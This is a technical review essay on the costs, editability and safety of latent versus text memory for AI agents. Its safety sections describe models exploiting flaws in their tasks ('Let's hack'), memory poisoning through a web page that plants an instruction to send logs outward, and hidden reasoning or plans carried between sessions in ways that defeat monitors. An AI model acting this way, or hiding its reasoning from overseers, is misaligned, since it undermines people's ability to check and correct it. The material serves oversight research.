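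$$\frac{bN}{\beta} > \frac{2PN+2LdN^2}{R} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta < \frac{bR}{2P+2LdN}$$

For the 100,000-token history, loading the cache is faster than rereading the text only if the drive delivers more than about 1.2 gigabytes per second. At 0.5 gigabytes per second, loading the full cache would take 26 seconds, while the processor could reread the text in 10.5. For a 2,000-token session the threshold rises to 3.2 gigabytes per second, because attention takes much less work per token on a short text. Adding processors also raises the threshold. Eight processors sharing the prefill of the 100,000-token history would finish in about 1.3 seconds, half the time it takes to load the cache from the 5-gigabyte-per-second drive.

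Yao and colleagues' timings for CacheBlend suggest that loading a cache can take almost as long as recomputing it. Scaled up to a full recomputation of the 4,000-token text, they imply that the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 milliseconds per layer to recompute the cache and 16 to load it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures are about 47 and 4 milliseconds. Loading is therefore most attractive for large models, long histories and compressed caches. At a compression ratio of 16, the threshold loading speed for the 100,000-token history falls to 0.08 gigabytes per second, which an ordinary hard disk can reach.

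### How many reads repay the cost of writing

If writing a memory costs an extra $W$, reading the text costs $R_{\text{text}}$ each time and reading the memory costs $R_{\text{mem}}$, the memory pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{W}{R_{\text{text}}-R_{\text{mem}}}$$

later reads. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, the 100,000-token history costs $0.80 to read as ordinary input and $0.02 to read from the cache. Writing it to the five-minute cache costs $1.00, an extra $0.20, which the first later read repays. The one-hour cache costs an extra $0.80, and $0.80/0.78$ is just over one, so it takes two reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same numbers of reads as a general rule for its models.

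Google charges for storage time, so whether a cache saves money also depends on how often the agent reads it. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cached read of 100,000 tokens saves $0.18, but storage costs $0.45 an hour, so the cache loses money unless the agent reads it at least three times an hour. On the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash, one read every 80 minutes is enough.

Because of these discounts, compressed memory has to be much shorter than the original to save money within a session. At a ratio of 16, the history shrinks to 6,250 tokens. If a provider charged for these as ordinary input, Fable 5.2 would cost $0.05 per read, more than the $0.02 for reading the full history from the cache. At these prices, an uncached shortened copy saves money only if it is over 40 times shorter than the cached original. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives prices of $10 for ordinary input and $1 for cached input, so for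 that model the copy has to be over 10 times shorter.

Developers normally can't send compressed tokens to these models. If Anthropic accepted them, cached them at its usual rate and charged $0.80 to compress the history, each read would cost $0.00125. The compression would pay for itself by the second read if the alternative were rereading uncached text, but it would take 43 reads if the alternative were reading the full history from a live cache. Compression would therefore save much more money between sessions, after the cache has expired, than within one.

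A cartridge must be read about 1,400 times to save as much processor time as its training used, assuming each read replaces a full prefill and ignoring the small amount of processor time each read takes. A team asking hundreds of questions a day would reach that number within a week or two.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, did a similar calculation for text memory, using measured API costs. A small model extracted facts from conversations of about 101,600 tokens, and GPT-5 mini answered questions from the 20 best matches. They compared this with giving GPT-5 mini the full conversation, assuming a 90 percent cache discount after the first question:

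| Questions asked | Extracted facts | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

The facts become cheaper at about the tenth question. This break-even point falls from 13 questions for a 30,000-token conversation to 9 for a 500,000-token one.

But the extracted facts gave correct answers to only 49.0 percent of the LongMemEval questions, compared with 82.4 percent for the full conversation. Over twenty questions, each correct answer therefore cost about 0.71 cents with the facts and 0.57 cents with the full conversation. The facts become cheaper per correct answer only after 35 to 40 questions. For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing costs at similar levels of task performance.

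The caching assumption matters just as much. If the questions arrive on different days, the cache expires and each reading of the conversation costs the full $0.0265. The facts then become cheaper at the second question instead of the tenth, although they are no more accurate.

### Why fewer tokens can mean a higher bill

An agent can lose money by compressing text that is already in the prompt cache. If an agent with a 100,000-token prompt on Fable 5.2 shortens the first 20,000 tokens to 1,250, the cached prefix no longer matches, and the server has to write all 81,250 tokens of the shortened prompt to the cache again at $10 per million. That request costs about $0.81 instead of $0.02. Each later request costs $0.00375 less because it reads 18,750 fewer cached tokens, so the agent would need about 211 more requests to recover the loss.

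Compressing a tool's output before it first enters the prompt avoids this problem. Weinberger and Hozez write the input cost of one token of tool output as

$$p\,(\mu_w + k\,\mu_r)$$

where $p$ is the ordinary input price, $\mu_w$ and $\mu_r$ are the multipliers for cache writes and reads, and $k$ is the number of later requests that reuse the token. With their values of 1.25 and 0.1, a token that the agent rereads 3.5 times costs $1.6p$. Removing it early saves all of that, provided the agent doesn't need it.

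The saving can disappear when the agent needs the text that was removed. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Code 2,908 times on 103 programming tasks and compared the bills. They tested RTK, an open-source compression tool; an experimental version of it that also ranked and grouped search results; and Headroom, a program that rewrites requests on their way to the model. Success rates were between 96 and 98 percent for every setup. The experimental version cut the tokens in tool outputs by 38.4 percent, but the average bill rose by 6.8 percent. Standard RTK cut these tokens by only 1.3 percent and reduced the bill by 2.7 percent.

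The experimental version saved money while the agent was searching for code. But later in the task, the agent repeated searches more often, spent more turns on diagnosis and testing, and made its first edit about one turn later. These added costs were about four times the savings from the search phase.

The compression tools also had little opportunity to save money. Reading and writing the prompt cache made up about 80 percent of the bill, and most of the cached text was Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions, which the compression tools didn't touch. Tool outputs accounted for about 3.3 percent of costs, so removing 38.4 percent of them could reduce the bill by at most about 1.3 percent.

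These tasks averaged only four or five turns, so the agent's history stayed small. An agent with a long history would have more to gain, but a separate test on 529 longer sessions also found no clear saving. In that test, standard RTK reduced cost by 1.3 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. An early build of the experimental version cost 6.5 percent more, and Headroom cost 60.9 percent more.

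The effect also depends on the agent. Headroom raised Claude Code's costs by 48.4 percent in the main test. With OpenAI's Codex, it lowered the estimated cost by 12.5 percent over 40 tasks with the same success rate, but the tasks took more than three times as long. Headroom recorded no compressed tokens in the Codex runs, so compression probably didn't cause the saving.

### Savings that grow over a session

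*An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (September 2026) measured how savings accumulate with a gateway, a program between the agent and the model's provider. The gateway, whose developers ran the study, uses a 4-billion-parameter model to shorten files and tool outputs to about a quarter of their length.

Compressing content saved only about 2 percent of the prompt per turn in one coding task. But the shortened text stays in the history, so the agent saves those tokens again each time it sends that history. In another session, of five turns, the total saving after $N$ turns was roughly $3{,}350N^2$ tokens, reaching 83,710 tokens (22 percent) by the fifth turn. The formula is based on that session alone, and the researchers expect this growth to stop around turn 12 to 15, when the uncompressed history would fill a 200,000-token window.

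The saving in money was small. At Claude Sonnet's cache-read price of $0.30 per million tokens, 83,710 tokens cost about 2.5 cents, though text the agent reads for the first time costs more. Differences in how the agent worked affected the total cost far more. In one comparison, the run with compression cost $0.64 and the run without it cost $0.23, mainly because the compressed run took 18 turns instead of 7. On another setup, the compressed run took fewer turns and cost less.

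The gateway saved more reliably by leaving out descriptions of tools the agent was unlikely to need, which removed about 21,000 tokens on every turn. It also let the agent request the original text of anything the gateway had compressed. When the researchers removed this option, the agent tried to reconstruct the exact text by searching and rereading. The run took 46 turns and cost $1.85, 3.2 times as much as with the option.

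### What carries over to latent memory

Both studies compressed text into shorter text, but non-text memory is likely to cause the extra turns too, because they come from missing information. Zou and colleagues saw the same behavior with compressed tokens, when agents kept reopening files to recover lines they had copied incorrectly. The limit on savings also applies to non-text memory, since an agent that compresses only tool outputs must still process the rest of the prompt in full.

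With non-text memory, changing one passage doesn't always require recomputing the cache for everything after it. A company that runs its own model can replace the cache entries for that passage and keep the later ones. This avoids a second prefill, but the result is approximate because the model computed the later entries when it could still see the full passage.

Such a company also pays for processors and memory rather than for tokens at a provider's prices. Fitting 135 users on a processor instead of 8 saves it money, even though its customers might see a cached token as nearly free. Latent memory therefore makes more economic sense for model providers and companies with their own servers than for developers who buy access through an API.

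### Searching the text instead

The strongest argument against latent memory is that an agent rarely needs its whole history. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, the retrieved facts averaged 1,046 tokens, about a hundredth of the conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, prefilling 1,000 tokens takes about 0.04 seconds and produces a 131-megabyte cache, less than a sixth the size of the full history's cache after 16-fold compression. On Fable 5.2, 1,000 tokens cost $0.008 even without caching, less than half the price of reading the full history from the cache. Retrieving text also lets the agent open the exact passage that contains a commit hash.

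The low accuracy in that test is only partly evidence against retrieval, because the system searched extracted facts rather than the original wording. In one example, it had stored a user's interest in art but not the dates of two museum visits, so it couldn't work out the number of days between them. Searching the original wording worked much better in An's test on the same benchmark, and it keeps most of the cost advantage because the agent still reads only a few passages.

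Retrieval works less well when the answer depends on most of a text. A cartridge can make sense in that case if many people ask about the same large document. When each question needs the whole document, selective retrieval can't match the gain in server speed that Eyuboglu and colleagues measured.

An agent can also search for latent memories, as Hardalov and colleagues did with cartridges. But once a search has reduced 100,000 tokens to 1,000, compressing those by a further factor of 16 saves only about 940 tokens. At Fable 5.2's ordinary input price, this saves three-quarters of a cent per question, and one extra turn caused by a missing detail could easily cost more.

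## Whether people can read, correct and delete memory that is not text

Latent memory may take an agent less compute to read than text, but a person can't open it and see what it contains. If notes from Monday's session are in a text file, the user can read the line about the date library, change it, and use Git to find out when the agent wrote it. The user can also delete a phone number that the agent copied by mistake or an instruction that came from a malicious web page. Someone supervising the agent can notice if its notes contain a plan that nobody asked for.

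Storing memory outside the weights doesn't guarantee that these operations work. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, measures the share of requests to change or delete a memory that take effect, counting only facts that the agent was shown to know beforehand. HippoRAG, a retrieval system, erased nothing because it deletes only by exact text and the requests were in everyday language. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. If the user deletes the line about the date library, a summary the agent wrote earlier may still mention the dislike.

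### What each kind of memory allows

Most ways of reading, correcting or deleting memory that isn't text depend on whether the system kept the original text and whether it stores each session separately.

| Memory | How people can read it | How they can trace a fact | Cleanest way to correct or delete one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved KV cache | Read the original text | Each entry belongs to one token | Edit the text and recompute the cache from that point |
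| Compressed tokens | Read the original text, or decode part of it | To a passage or document | Edit the text and compress it again |
| Latent pool | Decode part of it, with a trained decoder | Only if the system labels its vectors | Restore an earlier pool and reread the later text |
| Neural memory | Question the model | Only through a separate log | Restore earlier weights and reread the later text |
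| Main model's weights | Question the model | Only through a separate log | Retrain from earlier weights without the fact |

Deleting the entries for a phone number from a saved cache may not fully remove it, because the keys and values of later tokens can still contain traces of the number. Recomputing the cache from text without the number solves this. For a 2,000-token session on Llama 3.1 8B, a full prefill takes about 0.08 seconds at the speed assumed in the estimates above. Correcting a cartridge takes much more compute, because it has to be trained again.

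A memory pool like MemoryLLM's gradually overwrites itself, but nobody can predict exactly when a particular fact will disappear. MemoryLLM deletes vectors at random, and it takes about 164 updates, or 84,000 tokens of further reading, before the expected number of a passage's vectors left in each layer falls below one. A developer could label the vectors by source and delete a passage's vectors immediately. However, the model computes each new set of vectors partly from the most recent existing ones, so some of the passage's information may already have spread to later vectors.

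The same problem is worse in neural memory because every update changes the same weights. If an assistant reads 30,000 tokens a day, removing something it read 100 days ago by restoring old weights means rereading the roughly 3 million tokens that came after it.

A separate log can help with any of these designs. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that every memory entry have a record tracing it back to the event that created it, through any summaries or merges. *Learning to Remember* (2026) recommends similar records for memory in weights, along with logs of every edit. Such a log shows which sessions went into a memory, but not which of them caused a particular answer. An agent that reads notes can at least point to the line it used.

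### Undoing a poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting false information or harmful instructions in an agent's memory. Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Checking the current prompt doesn't help, because the harmful material is already in memory.

Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a false instruction to send error logs to an outside address. If the agent copies the instruction into its notes, a search for the address will find it. That search won't work if the agent stores the page as vectors or trains on it, so the team running the agent would have to identify the page from a record of what the agent read and rebuild the memory without it.

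Restoring an old copy of an agent's memory can bring back deleted information. If a user deletes a phone number on Tuesday and the team restores Monday's memory on Thursday, the number comes back. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore requires a rollback to apply all later deletions to the restored copy. Text memory needs this safeguard too, but a program can remove a line from an old file far more easily than a fact from an old set of weights. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their review of 435 works, most of which focus on storing and retrieving information.

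### Editing and unlearning

Model editing changes selected weights directly to alter one fact. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ returns $Wk$ for a key $k$, and a developer wants it to return $v^*$. The smallest change that does this is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The output for any other key $k'$ then changes by

$$\frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k}\,(v^*-Wk)$$

If $k$ stands for the date library, $k'$ stands for a calendar library, and the fraction is 0.3, the calendar library's output receives 30 percent of the correction. Practical methods are designed to limit this overlap, but they can't check every key the model might use. *Learning to Remember* therefore recommends testing whether an edit changes only the intended behavior or silently spreads to unrelated contexts.

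An edit can also change too little when a method such as SEAL has trained the model on a passage's implications as well as its wording. If the team's reason for rejecting the login design turns out to be wrong, correcting that statement may not remove the conclusion that upload progress shouldn't be in working memory.

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain material. One simple way is to run gradient descent in reverse, which raises the loss on that material. Like learning new facts, this can damage other abilities because they share the weights being changed. The damage probably depends heavily on how many shared weights change, since Lin and colleagues saw far less forgetting when they changed only a few memory slots. But their experiments added facts instead of removing them, so the results are only indirect evidence about unlearning.

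It is also hard to confirm that a fact is gone. A model that no longer answers "What is the user's birthday?" might still reveal the date when asked for the user's star sign and age. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore defines successful forgetting as a limit on what a stated set of questions can recover. The tester must first show that the memory held the information before the deletion. Membership inference, which attackers use to learn what an adapter was trained on, could be another check.

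Du calls unlearning immature and asks where exactly in the weights a user's birthday would be. Du says most deployed agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect because of this difficulty and the cost of updates.

Deleting everything about one user is much easier than deleting one fact, if that user's memory is stored separately. An operator can delete the file containing a person's adapter, cartridge or saved neural memory and leave the main model unchanged. If the operator has trained one set of shared weights on many people's sessions, there is no separate file to delete for each person.

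### Access and erasure under data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as data that a company must keep by law. The rules apply to personal data in any format, so storing a user's history as vectors doesn't by itself exempt a company from them. A vector computed from one person's history and stored under that person's account would be hard to call anonymous.

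The regulation also requires companies to respond in an intelligible form. A list of 4,096 numbers would hardly meet that standard. A company could provide the text that the vectors encode, but if it has deleted that text, it would need a reliable way to decode them. Keeping the text makes access and correction easier, but it also leaves one more copy to erase, along with any summaries, caches, adapters and backups.

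*FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial agents, notes that users can delete memories by removing old chats or individual entries, but that removing information from a model's parameters requires unlearning or editing. A company that trained shared weights on a user's sessions would therefore have to rely on methods that can't yet guarantee complete removal.

### Why unreadable memory worries safety researchers

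An agent could also carry a goal or a plan between sessions without anyone seeing it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, explains that a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through this text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. The text therefore serves as the model's working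 memory, and people can usually understand it because models learn from human writing. Researchers have caught models exploiting flaws in their tasks partly because the models wrote things like "Let's hack."

This argument is about reasoning within a task, but it also applies to memory files. If an agent's weights are fixed and it saves only text, anything one session passes to a later one must be in that text. A plan developed over several sessions would have to pass through the notes, where a person or another model could look for it. Latent memory would remove this opportunity to check for such plans.

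*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, describes agents whose long-term memory is a bundle of vectors. Some memory banks last for one task, while others are shared by all the agents that work for a person, a company or a type of job. In March 2027, the scenario's fictional company also gives its agents "neuralese", which lets a model pass its internal vectors back to its own early layers instead of writing its thoughts as text. Researchers have to ask the model to translate its thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools.

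The scenario estimates, from the size of a model's internal vectors, that neuralese could transmit over 1,000 times as much information as text. The usable capacity is probably smaller, since the trained vectors in Kuratov and colleagues' tests held roughly 300 times as much information as one token can carry, which is still enough for a detailed plan.

*AI 2027* treats the adoption of neuralese as uncertain. It says that no leading company was known to have used neuralese in its best models, probably because the gains were too small to justify slower training. It predicts that this balance will change by April 2027, but says that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice.

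### Measuring how much reasoning can stay hidden

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to compare designs before anyone trains them. They count the longest series of calculation steps that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of length $d$ and an input of $S$ tokens, this depth is roughly

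$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of length 4,096, so with its full context of about 131,000 tokens the depth is $32 \times (48+17+17) = 2{,}624$.

Text memory doesn't increase this depth, because each session starts again from readable notes. With latent memory, the longest chain of memories determines the depth. If each of 30 sessions read vectors from the previous session and wrote new ones for the next, the depth could reach about 79,000. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A model with a long hidden path doesn't necessarily reason along it, and Sheffield and colleagues consider opaque memory banks somewhat less concerning than hidden reasoning that repeats at every step.

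A saved cache of a readable transcript should add no depth by this measure, because a model could compute the same cache from the text in one pass. Test-time training adds depth if the weights change while the agent works. Sheffield and colleagues are more worried about TTT-E2E than about simpler versions, because its preparation explicitly trains the model to store useful information in its weights for later. They don't count ordinary training between sessions, which they treat as separate from the agent's own reasoning, so a low depth doesn't mean that people can read everything an agent has learned.

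Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on AI companies to disclose whether their agents store shared memories as latent vectors, exchange such vectors, or receive parts of one another's KV caches. It also recommends that outside experts verify these disclosures.

### Translating latent memory into words

Supporters of latent memory can reply that people don't need to read vectors if a decoder can translate them. NextMem, which turns a passage into 15 vectors and back, is the most direct test of this idea. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores ranging from 0.86 for text from English exams to 0.98 for short Wikipedia passages.

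Their examples show which kinds of errors remain. They encoded a profile of an invented woman named Alice at three lengths. The decoded text matched the 91-word version almost perfectly. At 190 words, about the model's limit, it changed her home from Los Angeles to San Francisco, her Tesla Model 3 to a Model S and her cat to a rabbit. At 263 words, it ended with "She has no dietary restrictions," although the original said that Alice was severely allergic to peanuts.

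The last example was longer than the system was designed to handle, so it isn't a fair measure of normal performance. But the decoded text was fluent, and someone reviewing it without the original would have no reason to doubt the sentence about Alice's diet.

NextMem might also let a system correct one sentence in a memory by replacing only the vectors for that sentence. Zhang and colleagues changed names and other details in an eight-sentence paragraph, one sentence at a time, and each change mainly affected the vectors in the corresponding part of the memory. This experiment only located the information and did not test replacing the vectors.

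Other methods try to translate a model's ordinary activations, which no one trained it to make readable. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, retrain a copy of a model to describe the original's activations in words. A second component reconstructs the activations from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Sheffield and colleagues warn that optimizing too strongly for reconstruction could turn the words into an arbitrary code, from which the activations could be reconstructed almost perfectly even though the apparent meaning of the words had little to do with them.

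*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reviews similar attempts on models that reason in vectors. In one study, a classifier trained on the vectors detected harmful reasoning in a deliberately corrupted model, even when its output looked harmless. Another study recovered some intermediate steps from mathematical reasoning. Vectors therefore aren't completely opaque, but a classifier finds only the property it was trained to detect, while a person reading notes can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability tools will fully replace readable reasoning, and expect these tools to become less effective as models grow.

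### When readable text misleads

Text doesn't always reveal what drives a model's behavior. Korbak and colleagues describe written reasoning as incomplete and warn that a model may do some harmful reasoning in its activations while the text looks harmless. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states usually explain a model's reasoning better than its written steps do, with exceptions such as tasks that force the model to write out intermediate results or tool plans.

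*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) identifies three ways monitoring written reasoning can fail. The text may omit the relevant information or make it hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. All three can happen with memory files. For example, an agent's note could record that it chose a library for speed when it actually did so because of an instruction on a web page. The paper also found that training can make written reasoning more informative, though it does not establish how well the improvement survives further training.

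These problems make notes less trustworthy as explanations, but notes can still limit what passes between sessions. Even if a note misstates why the agent made a decision, a later session receives only the note, not the hidden reasoning behind it. A model could give ordinary words a private meaning, but reviewers would have the same text as the agent and could rewrite or delete it.

This advantage depends partly on models continuing to need readable text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models before release and report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

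### Memory that is hidden but not necessarily latent

A company can also hide text from users. *FORGETMENOT* distinguishes visible memory, which users can inspect, from internal memory, which may be hidden from them. Encryption makes text unreadable to anyone without the key.

When OpenAI's developer platform compacts a long conversation, it keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning with a single encrypted item, according to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer sends this item back with the next request so that the model can continue. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes the item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. OpenAI also describes it as "opaque and not intended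 to be human-interpretable."

The developer can't read the item, and these descriptions don't make clear whether it contains words or vectors. The documentation quoted on the forum refers to the model's "latent understanding", which might suggest vectors. But ExOpenAI, a software library for using the platform, describes the contents as an encrypted "compaction summary", which suggests text.

If Monday's session went through this process, the user's message about the date library would stay readable. The model's account of the rejected design and the command output containing the commit hash would go into the encrypted item. A developer could delete the whole item but couldn't correct one mistake in it, find out which tool result led to a particular belief, or check it for a poisoned instruction. OpenAI presumably could do these things, since its servers must decrypt the item before the model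 can use it.

The encryption benefits privacy because the developer can hold the stored copy under zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's data after handling a request. Developers can also log the messages and tool results they sent, which would let them recover the commit hash but not the model's encrypted reasoning.

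## Whether learning in weights will replace memory files

An agent that stored everything it learned in its weights would not need memory files. Researchers and companies disagree about whether agents will do this.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) expect models to store in their weights most of what agents now keep in files. Today, an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and handles its tools and notes, manages much of the agent's memory. They predict that the harness will mainly train the model, "staying thin rather than accumulating an ever-growing list of files." The co-founders of Engram, a startup that builds memory for AI agents, have a similar aim. *Memory and Continual Learning*, Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview with two of them, describes a plan to train a team's knowledge into a model until it knows the company as well as someone who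 has worked there for several years.

Others expect files to remain, because text is easy to write and control and better models make better use of it. Kumar found that searching plain logs works better as models improve. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, predicts that models will keep getting better at using written memory, especially if developers train them for it. The essay reports that the model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a stored note where it isn't relevant, while Claude ignores the same note.

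A third forecast is that agents will use both weights and files, for different purposes. Lorica suggests that training may build general skills, while external memory stays easier to inspect, correct and roll back. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) similarly predicts, despite the founders' larger ambition, that agents will keep writing notes and will learn to use them through training.

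Removing either the files or the training from an agent that has both would help to distinguish these forecasts:

| Forecast | Effect of removing the files | Effect of removing the training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights absorb the files | Little loss | Large loss |
| Files remain | Large loss | Little loss, and less as models improve |
| Weights and files divide the work | Clear loss | Clear loss |

"Training" here means training on the work of one user or team. Every forecast allows for developers training each new model in general skills, including how to use notes.

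### Tests that include only text memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience in six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In each area, the agent works through a series of problems that share a hidden structure. One series has 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers what the tables contain should do better over the series. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

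To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers also ran each agent without memory of earlier problems. The normalized gain is

$$\hat{g}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}}-\bar r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{none}}}$$

where the $\bar r$ terms are average scores with and without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If memory raises an agent's average from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1, the gain is 25 percent, because the agent has captured a quarter of the possible improvement. These are the average gains for the two models tested with the most kinds of memory:

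| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent with compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Mem0, which retrieves extracted facts | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which updates a written playbook | – | 8.6% |
| Notepad that the model maintains | 18.2% | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems designed to manage memory. The result is less clear for Mem0, which matched the full history on GPT-5.4. ACE did much worse and cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the full history. But each series had only tens of problems, and an agent that had worked for months couldn't fit its full history into the context window.

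The notepad's one advantage was that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was the best at carrying useful knowledge across a change in the task, although it adapted less well to new information afterward. Agents commonly held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

None of the systems updated its weights, so the benchmark can't show whether training would have done better than text. The researchers say they hope to add systems that update their weights.

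*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled series of tasks, in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, with ordinary series, in which earlier work is not guaranteed to help. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning, and the paper measures how much experience from earlier tasks improves performance on later ones.

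In AgentCL, the ordinary series of tasks barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled series showed clearer differences in how well agents learned. On ordinary series and on tasks set aside for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. A benchmark can therefore make all memory look useless if its tasks have little in common. AgentCL tested only memory outside the weights, so it too lacks the comparison with training.

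*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses simulated office work in which agents must pass one level before starting the next. It also identifies continual learning as a major difficulty for current harnesses.

### Notes and weights on the same puzzles

Continual-ARC includes a system that updates its weights. Continual-ARC uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The main series has 200 puzzles. Each of its 25 rules comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help.

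The agent pays one point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it requests. It can make eight wrong attempts and request eight examples, and failing a puzzle costs the full 16 points. After the series, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. One uses new grids for the 25 familiar rules and the other uses 100 new rules. They measure learning as the share of costs saved:

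$$S=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

where $U$ is what the agent spends and $U_0$ is what the same agent spends when the researchers wipe its memory before every puzzle. An agent that spends 35 percent of its budget instead of 50 has saved 0.30.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, the only model whose weights they trained:

| What the agent keeps | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
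| Its own notes | None measurable | None measurable |
| Notes and programs by a stronger model, with expert instructions | 0.34 | None measurable |
| The worked examples it paid for | 0.37 | None measurable |
| One tested program per rule | 0.65 | None measurable |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

To train the weights, the researchers let Qwen attempt the puzzles and had a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, show what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached. They used these examples to update a LoRA adapter between puzzles. GLM also wrote the notes and programs in the second row, so Qwen had the same teacher in both cases, but only training helped it with new rules.

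Text memory did better with stronger models. When the researchers told GLM exactly how to write, test and reuse a program for each rule, it saved 0.74 on familiar rules. GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 with the same advice in three harnesses. Without the advice, the harnesses saved little or nothing. The harnesses could therefore store useful knowledge, but the models didn't recognize what to keep on their own. Even with the advice, none of the text systems saved a measurable amount on new rules.

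The results fit a division of work between saved programs and trained weights quite well. Saved programs helped Qwen about as much as trained weights did on puzzles with familiar rules, but only the trained weights helped on puzzles with new rules. However, part of the gain on new rules came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness but 31 in a simpler setup without tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had also learned something about solving the puzzles.

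The training also depended on a stronger teacher. Lenton and colleagues tried to train Qwen without one, but the methods they used didn't work. A leading model has no stronger teacher to copy, so this result doesn't show that it could improve this way from its own work. The puzzles also contain no names, dates or company facts, which make up much of what agents keep in files.

Other evidence also favors learning in weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight updates transferred better to later work and caused less forgetting than learning through the context window, though on only one task.

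### Training a model to use its notes

Engram's experiment, published in November 2026, is the most direct test of combining the two. Engram has a commercial interest in the result. It trains models on customers' information, and its first product is an agent service for large shared workspaces, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Its founders include Sabri Eyuboglu, who worked on cartridges, and Jessy Lin, who worked on sparse fine-tuning.

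The experiment used three workspaces:

- A synthetic law firm with about 100 million tokens of emails, memos, contracts and spreadsheets. One task was to find antitrust matters that had received regulatory clearance.
- A data warehouse for a fictional office-supplies business, with inconsistent names and definitions. Tasks included deciding whether to approve more spending on advertising.
- Engram's own internal workspace, where questions required following changes over time, such as how a team's goals had developed.

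A separate agent running on Claude Sonnet and Haiku wrote notes on each workspace. Engram then trained smaller models to use the notes. It trained Qwen 3.8 27B for the law firm's workspace and its own, and GLM-5.3-Flash for the warehouse. The trained models could read the notes and the original material but never wrote notes. The notes, tools and instructions stayed fixed during training.

Engram trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and penalizing cost, then tested it on different questions. The baseline was the same model with the same notes and instructions, which Engram had already optimized, so the comparison isolates the effect of training better than many latent-memory experiments do.

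Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat leading models that had the same notes. Training cost about 5 to 30 percent as much as building the notes, and Engram estimates that the training would pay for itself within days. This estimate compares the trained model with a more expensive leading model of similar accuracy, so a company that already uses a small model would save less.

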